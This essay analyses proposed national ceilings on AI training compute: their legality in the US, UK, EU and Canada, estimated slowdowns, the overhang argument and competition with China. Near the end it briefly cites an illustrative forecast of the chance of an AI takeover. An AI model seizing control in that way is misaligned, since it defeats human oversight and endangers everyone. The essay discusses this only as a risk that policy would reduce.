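Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It recognises "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools, including computational resources", as quoted in Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" and serve a compelling interest in protecting people's health or safety, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental constitutional rights, and those laws often fail it.

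Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring is harder to prove, because developers would again point to milder alternatives such as testing. A capability ceiling limited to named dangerous abilities would meet that requirement better than a compute ceiling, which also stops harmless models.

Montana's right-to-compute law would constrain the state's agencies and local governments more than its legislature. An ordinary statute cannot normally stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting one, so Montana could enact a ceiling and state that it applies despite the right to compute. A right in the state constitution would be a much stronger barrier. New Hampshire considered adding one, but its House rejected the proposal by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025).

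Barkley and Chinault's *Right to compute explained* lists right-to-compute bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire, but only Montana's had become law by the spring of 2026. Arizona has a narrower statute that stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

Barkley and Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws. They object even to compute thresholds aimed at the largest developers, because these set a precedent for lower ones. As an example of an infringement, they describe a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server. No home server could approach 10^25 operations in a reasonable time, though one might eventually exceed a ceiling that was repeatedly lowered as software improved.

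### The United Kingdom

The British Parliament could enact either kind of ceiling. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and Parliament does not need to show that it has power over commerce. It has already set a fixed limit on one kind of research with the 14-day rule, which bans research on embryos beyond that age.

A company could still challenge a ceiling under the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect in British law to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention's First Protocol protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. If a court found that a ceiling violated this right, it could issue a declaration of incompatibility. The ceiling would stay in force, but ministers and Parliament would be under pressure to amend it, and the company could take its case to the European Court of Human Rights. Courts can usually quash regulations that ministers make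 under an act, however, so a number in the act itself is safer than one that a minister sets.

Judges would ask four questions, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013):

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without unacceptable compromise?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

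A ceiling on future training would probably survive a property-rights challenge. It would control how a company uses its chips without taking them, and states do not normally have to compensate owners for such controls. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the government compensated owners for the guns they surrendered but did not compensate dealers for lost business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a dealer's complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), partly because expected future income is not a possession.

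But if the state takes away property altogether, it must usually pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. An act that ordered companies to destroy models they had trained lawfully would therefore need a compensation scheme or strong evidence that the models were dangerous.

### The European Union

France or Germany would have much less freedom than Britain. The AI Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole Union, and according to its first recital, it prevents member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act expressly allows them. A national ban on selling general-purpose models above 10^25 operations would contradict the Act, which lets a provider sell such a model if it meets the duties for systemic risk.

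It is less certain whether a member state could ban training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market or enters service, and a member state could argue that it may regulate what the Act leaves out. The European Commission could answer that the recital mentions development, and that the Act already requires developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. Even if the member state won that argument, its ban would restrict companies' freedom to do business across borders, and the state would have to prove that the ban was a proportionate way to protect public security.

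In the EU, a national ban on training is easier to defend than a national ban on sales. The opposite would be true for a US state under the June draft.

Two exceptions offer a member state little help. The first, in the EU treaties, lets a state add stricter rules after the EU has harmonised a subject, but only if they protect the environment or the working environment, rest on new scientific evidence and address a problem specific to that state. Superintelligence is not a problem specific to one country. The second is that national security remains each state's responsibility, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

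The Union could adopt a ceiling itself, but a capability ceiling would differ from the existing bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, where some campaigners might hope to add it. Article 5 bans selling AI for certain purposes or using it in certain ways, such as for harmful manipulation or social scoring. A company may train a model that could score citizens, and breaks the law only if it markets or uses the model for that purpose. A capability ceiling would ban the ability itself, even in a model that was never released.

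The Union would therefore have to amend Article 2(8) as well as Article 5, or pass a separate regulation. The Commission would have to propose either measure, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to approve it. The Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold is not enough, because the threshold only determines which models have extra duties. Under Article 93 the Commission can already ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but that power applies only after training.

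Opponents could also contest the legal basis for a ceiling. The AI Act rests mainly on the Union's power to improve the internal market. The Court of Justice accepted in *Swedish Match* (2004) that this power can support a complete ban on selling a product, in that case tobacco for oral use. A ban on training a model that nobody intends to sell is less closely connected to the market.

Companies would also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the Court of Justice said in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. Any limit must still be proportionate, meaning it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose excessive burdens. University laboratories could also cite Article 13, which protects scientific research.

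*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) suggests how much evidence the Union would need for a ceiling. The Union had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although scientists had not proved that they would. A European court upheld the ban as a precaution but said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have been enough. The evidence would support a ceiling on the most capable systems better than one at 10^25 operations, as it would under the American test for burdens on speech.

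### Canada's test of a research ban

Canada's Parliament can pass criminal law for the whole country, while the provinces regulate most business and medicine. A criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a proper public purpose, such as protecting health or safety.

Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 banned some activities, including human cloning, and allowed others, such as research on embryos, only under federal rules and licences. Quebec challenged much of the act but accepted that Parliament could ban cloning. In *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), the Supreme Court split four to four, and Justice Thomas Cromwell's deciding opinion struck down most of the licensing system because it intruded on provincial powers.

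A short criminal ban on superintelligence would fit this precedent better than a federal training-licence system like ControlAI's. Parliament might still let officials set the technical details. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), the same court had upheld, by five votes to four, a criminal law under which ministers decided which toxic substances to restrict. A compute ceiling that officials could adjust would resemble that law, as long as its purpose remained to prevent a serious danger rather than to supervise the AI industry generally.

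## How much would a national ceiling slow frontier AI?

No country has enacted a ceiling on AI training, so the evidence about its effects is indirect. It comes from forecasts, comparisons between American and Chinese models, and models that developers trained with relatively little compute for other reasons. On that evidence, a US limit of 10^25 operations would set the leading companies back by about five months at first, and by between seven months and two years if the limit lasted two years. How much time the rest of the world gained would depend mostly on China.

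### What developers could still build

Under the ceiling, a company could train more efficient models below 10^25 operations, use more computation to run them, keep improving models it already has, or train abroad. Some developers already have models that perform very well with less training compute than the limit. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

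| Model | Release | Training compute | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | No estimate | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. It was 5.5 points behind GPT-5.2, one of the leading models at the time. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Kimi K2.5 was about five months behind:

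5.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.4 years

This is a rough basis for my estimate of the immediate setback. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and it gives Kimi K2.5's score a margin of error from 145 to 155. Moonshot could also learn from larger American models, and a long-lasting ceiling would stop American companies from producing new ones. But OpenAI or Google could learn from its own existing large models and would probably have far more chips for experiments, so it might do better than Moonshot did.

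A general score can also hide weaknesses. British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It did far worse than the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why. If distillation passes on ordinary abilities more easily than the hardest hacking skills, a ceiling might delay the dangerous abilities by more than five months.

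A ceiling on training would let developers use unlimited computation to run a finished model, unless the law also limited running speed, as Aguirre's proposal does. The computation for one training run of 5 × 10^26 operations could instead generate about 2.5 × 10^15 tokens with a model of 100 billion parameters, 160 times as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Reasoning models benefit from extra inference compute because they write out long chains of steps before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers also give reasoning models extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from inference alone. Caputo expects many more companies to reach the frontier if progress stops depending on huge pre-training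 runs, which would leave a regulator with more developers to watch.

More inference does not overcome every weakness in a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which each model had up to 100 million tokens to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

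Improving an existing model can recover a lot of capability. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, descends from the same base model as the version of V3 released that March. V3.2 scored 144.6 on an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, up from 136.5 for the March version. That is a gain of about 12 points a year, nearly as fast as the frontier, although DeepSeek was catching up with known results. Total training compute grew only from 3.4 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 operations, and every version stayed below 10^25.

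American companies could do the same with their small models. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill would stop such work on their largest ones, but a milder law that counted only new training would let it continue.

Researchers would probably keep finding better methods, too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements that Meta or DeepSeek had used and estimates the compute needed to develop each. Half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the count does not measure how much each improvement contributes, and the half that needed more compute could matter more.

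### Training abroad

Moving a training run abroad could in principle undo the whole slowdown, because the company could then train at any scale. No company has yet had reason to move a run to escape a ceiling, so the only evidence is about how much computing capacity other countries have. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 100,000 H100 processors for nearly five months, at the speed Meta achieved. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and the figures date from early 2025. The figures suggest that other countries could host a few very large runs but could not quickly replace America's data centres.

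Congress could also state that the ceiling covers American companies wherever they train. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Congress could then use export controls to keep chips from countries that would host training above the ceiling. The ceiling would be much harder to enforce against a foreign company with its own chips.

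### Estimates of the delay

The evidence on small models gives a starting point for estimating how far American developers would fall behind:

delay = initial setback + t × (1 − s)

Here t is how long the ceiling lasts and s is the share of normal progress that continues under it. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues implies that s is about 0.55, with a range from about 0.2 to 0.9. With an initial setback of five months, a two-year ceiling gives

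5 + 24 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 16 months

The range for s gives a delay of 7 to 24 months. This calculation assumes that nobody trains abroad or breaks the law, and that s stays constant. If companies ran out of improvements that work at small scale, s would fall and the delay would grow.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes another approach. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a given reliability, often 50%. The paper assumes that the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute:

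future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the horizon doubles every four months and the growth rate of compute then halves, the horizon will double every eight months instead. A milestone three doublings away will arrive a year late, and one six doublings away will arrive two years late. The delay is therefore longer for more advanced abilities, and the paper finds the same for higher reliability.

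The paper's own forecast is about slower spending, based on OpenAI's projections to 2030, rather than a legal limit. Its equation predicts no progress if compute stops growing, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's gains on almost constant training compute. The equation fits a ceiling better if "compute" means all the compute a company uses for research, since that could keep growing.

The AI Futures Project modelled a different restriction in August 2026. Once AI could fully automate software engineering, companies would have to spend 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Unlike this restriction, a ceiling on training stops every large run but does not limit the total compute for experiments.

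The project expects fixed shares to gain most of their time while AI capability is still relatively low. It would prefer to gain time later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A ceiling at 10^25 would start early, so it may have the same drawback.

The training pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to how much a national ceiling would slow frontier AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and an August Axios report describe a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments. The companies chose what to stop, and other work continued. Even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, the frontier would have been only about half a point lower on Epoch AI's index, a difference too small to detect when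 the margin of error for GPT-5.5 alone spans ten points. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, but a company's response to its own security failures does not show how an entire industry would adapt to a lasting law.

### The overhang argument

Opponents of a temporary ceiling argue that it would store up progress and then release it all at once. The stored capacity is called an overhang, and the argument has six premises:

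1. Companies keep adding chips while the ceiling applies.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The ceiling stops companies from using these chips and methods together in large runs.
4. The ceiling ends suddenly.
5. Companies can then quickly produce much more capable models.
6. The jump is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

If the largest run before the ceiling took 5 × 10^26 operations, then ending a limit of 10^25 would immediately permit runs 50 times as large. More chips would raise that figure. If the largest feasible run grows by a factor of h each year, the possible jump after t years is

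50 × h^t

| Yearly growth in the largest feasible run | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 times | 50 times | 50 times |
| 2 times | 100 times | 200 times | 800 times |
| 5 times, the recent trend | 250 times | 1,250 times | 31,250 times |

DeepSeek's progress is strong evidence for the second premise. But companies would use most better methods in their smaller models, so those gains would arrive while the ceiling was in force. Only methods that need larger runs would contribute to the jump.

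The first premise is plausible but uncertain. Companies could earn money by serving customers with their chips, so they would have some reason to keep buying them. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Nobody knows how much of that depends on the hope of training larger models. If investors expected a long ceiling, they might spend less, and chips bought at its start would be old by the time it ended.

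Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the law. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence would cause a jump only if Congress repealed it or a court struck it down. The bill's temporary pause is more likely to cause one, although licensing would slow it. A limit that rose in small steps would prevent most of the jump.

Grok 4's result is a reason to doubt the fifth premise. The model may have used 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, yet it scored slightly lower. A company that had gone years without a very large training run might need time to learn how to make one work. But it could prepare in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies could use a pause to generate training data for later.

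The project sees the overhang as a serious problem for long international agreements. It calls the idle compute "dry tinder" that could cause very fast progress if an agreement collapsed, and has proposed mutually assured destruction of compute as a safeguard. It considers the problem less important for a national restriction, which it does not expect to last as long.

The last premise is the least settled. An overhang would cancel some of the delay, but that alone would not make the ceiling harmful. Suppose the ceiling delays a model from 2028 to 2029, when it arrives in a sudden jump. Society has had another year to improve security and safety research, but has less experience with the models that would have come in between. Opponents have to show that the missing experience matters more than the extra year, and I know of no measurement that settles this.

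### Would the United States hand the lead to China?

ITIF says the Sanders-Casar bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage, because China would not stop when the United States did. The two countries' AI models are close. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

More recent measurements mostly concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest are now mainly Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models at four months, or eight points on its index. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points is closer to seven months of progress, so the estimated lag depends partly on the method.

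AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched leading models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, also on cyber abilities. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's index puts the overall performance gap at 2.7%, but a difference in test scores does not show how long the gap would take to close.

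These gaps also reflect what Chinese companies learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but expects Chinese companies to take about a year to catch up after an American halt because they would have no new American models to distil and fewer American methods to copy. MIRI estimates that catching up would take six months.

Both estimates assume that American progress stops, but a limit of 10^25 would let it continue with smaller runs. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were trained with less compute than that, so a US ceiling would bring American companies down to roughly the scale at which some of their closest rivals already work. Chinese companies would probably need larger runs to overtake American ones. American law would not forbid those runs, but a shortage of advanced chips might prevent them.

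So the evidence supports the claim that China could catch up, probably within about a year of a full American halt. It is weaker on whether China would then pull far ahead, and it can't show whether the Chinese government would let its companies continue towards superintelligence.

Supporters of a ceiling can point to the Sanders-Casar bill's instruction to seek international agreements. The AI Futures Project adds that China might adopt similar rules out of concern for its own safety, and that auditors who had enforced a domestic law would know more about enforcing a treaty. If China adopted no such rules, no treaty was reached, and Chinese dominance looked imminent, the United States could speed up again.

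The point about experience seems right but limited, since the project thinks an international agreement would need stronger technical checks than a domestic law. There is little evidence that China would follow an American example. Speeding up again would be easy under a rule that officials can adjust, but under the Sanders-Casar bill it could require an act of Congress.

The project also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If so, China might steal the models that American companies race to build, and a slower pace combined with better security could widen the American lead. Slowing down would help only if companies used the extra time to improve security, which a ceiling alone does not require.

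The MIRI researchers accept much of the objection, and write that even an American-Chinese agreement would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks national limits can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A US ceiling is therefore easiest to defend as a first step, and its value depends heavily on whether another country follows.

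### Benefits that would come later

ITIF also argues that AI's benefits are already real while many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. A ceiling would delay any medical discovery that depends on a larger model, and some patients would die in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda in favour of a global halt, lists delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt.

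Supporters can answer that the models behind today's benefits would stay in use, including those behind the productivity gains of 14% to 50% that Caixin Global cites from Stanford's index. Companies could also find new uses for those models and build better ones below the limit. This would reduce the loss from a ceiling but not remove it, since some discoveries may need abilities that only larger training runs can produce soon.

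What remains is a comparison of risks and costs. Let D be the delay in years, B the benefit lost in each year of delay, V the loss from a catastrophe, and p the amount by which the delay reduces its probability. The ceiling is worthwhile if

p × V > D × B

If a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of the delayed benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People who think extinction is possible will put the harm far higher, so they would accept a much smaller reduction. ITIF would reply that any reduction is speculative, and that it may be zero or negative if China continues development. The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, giving an example in which risk limits cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Those numbers are only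 illustrative, and the policy they describe is more flexible than a fixed ceiling.
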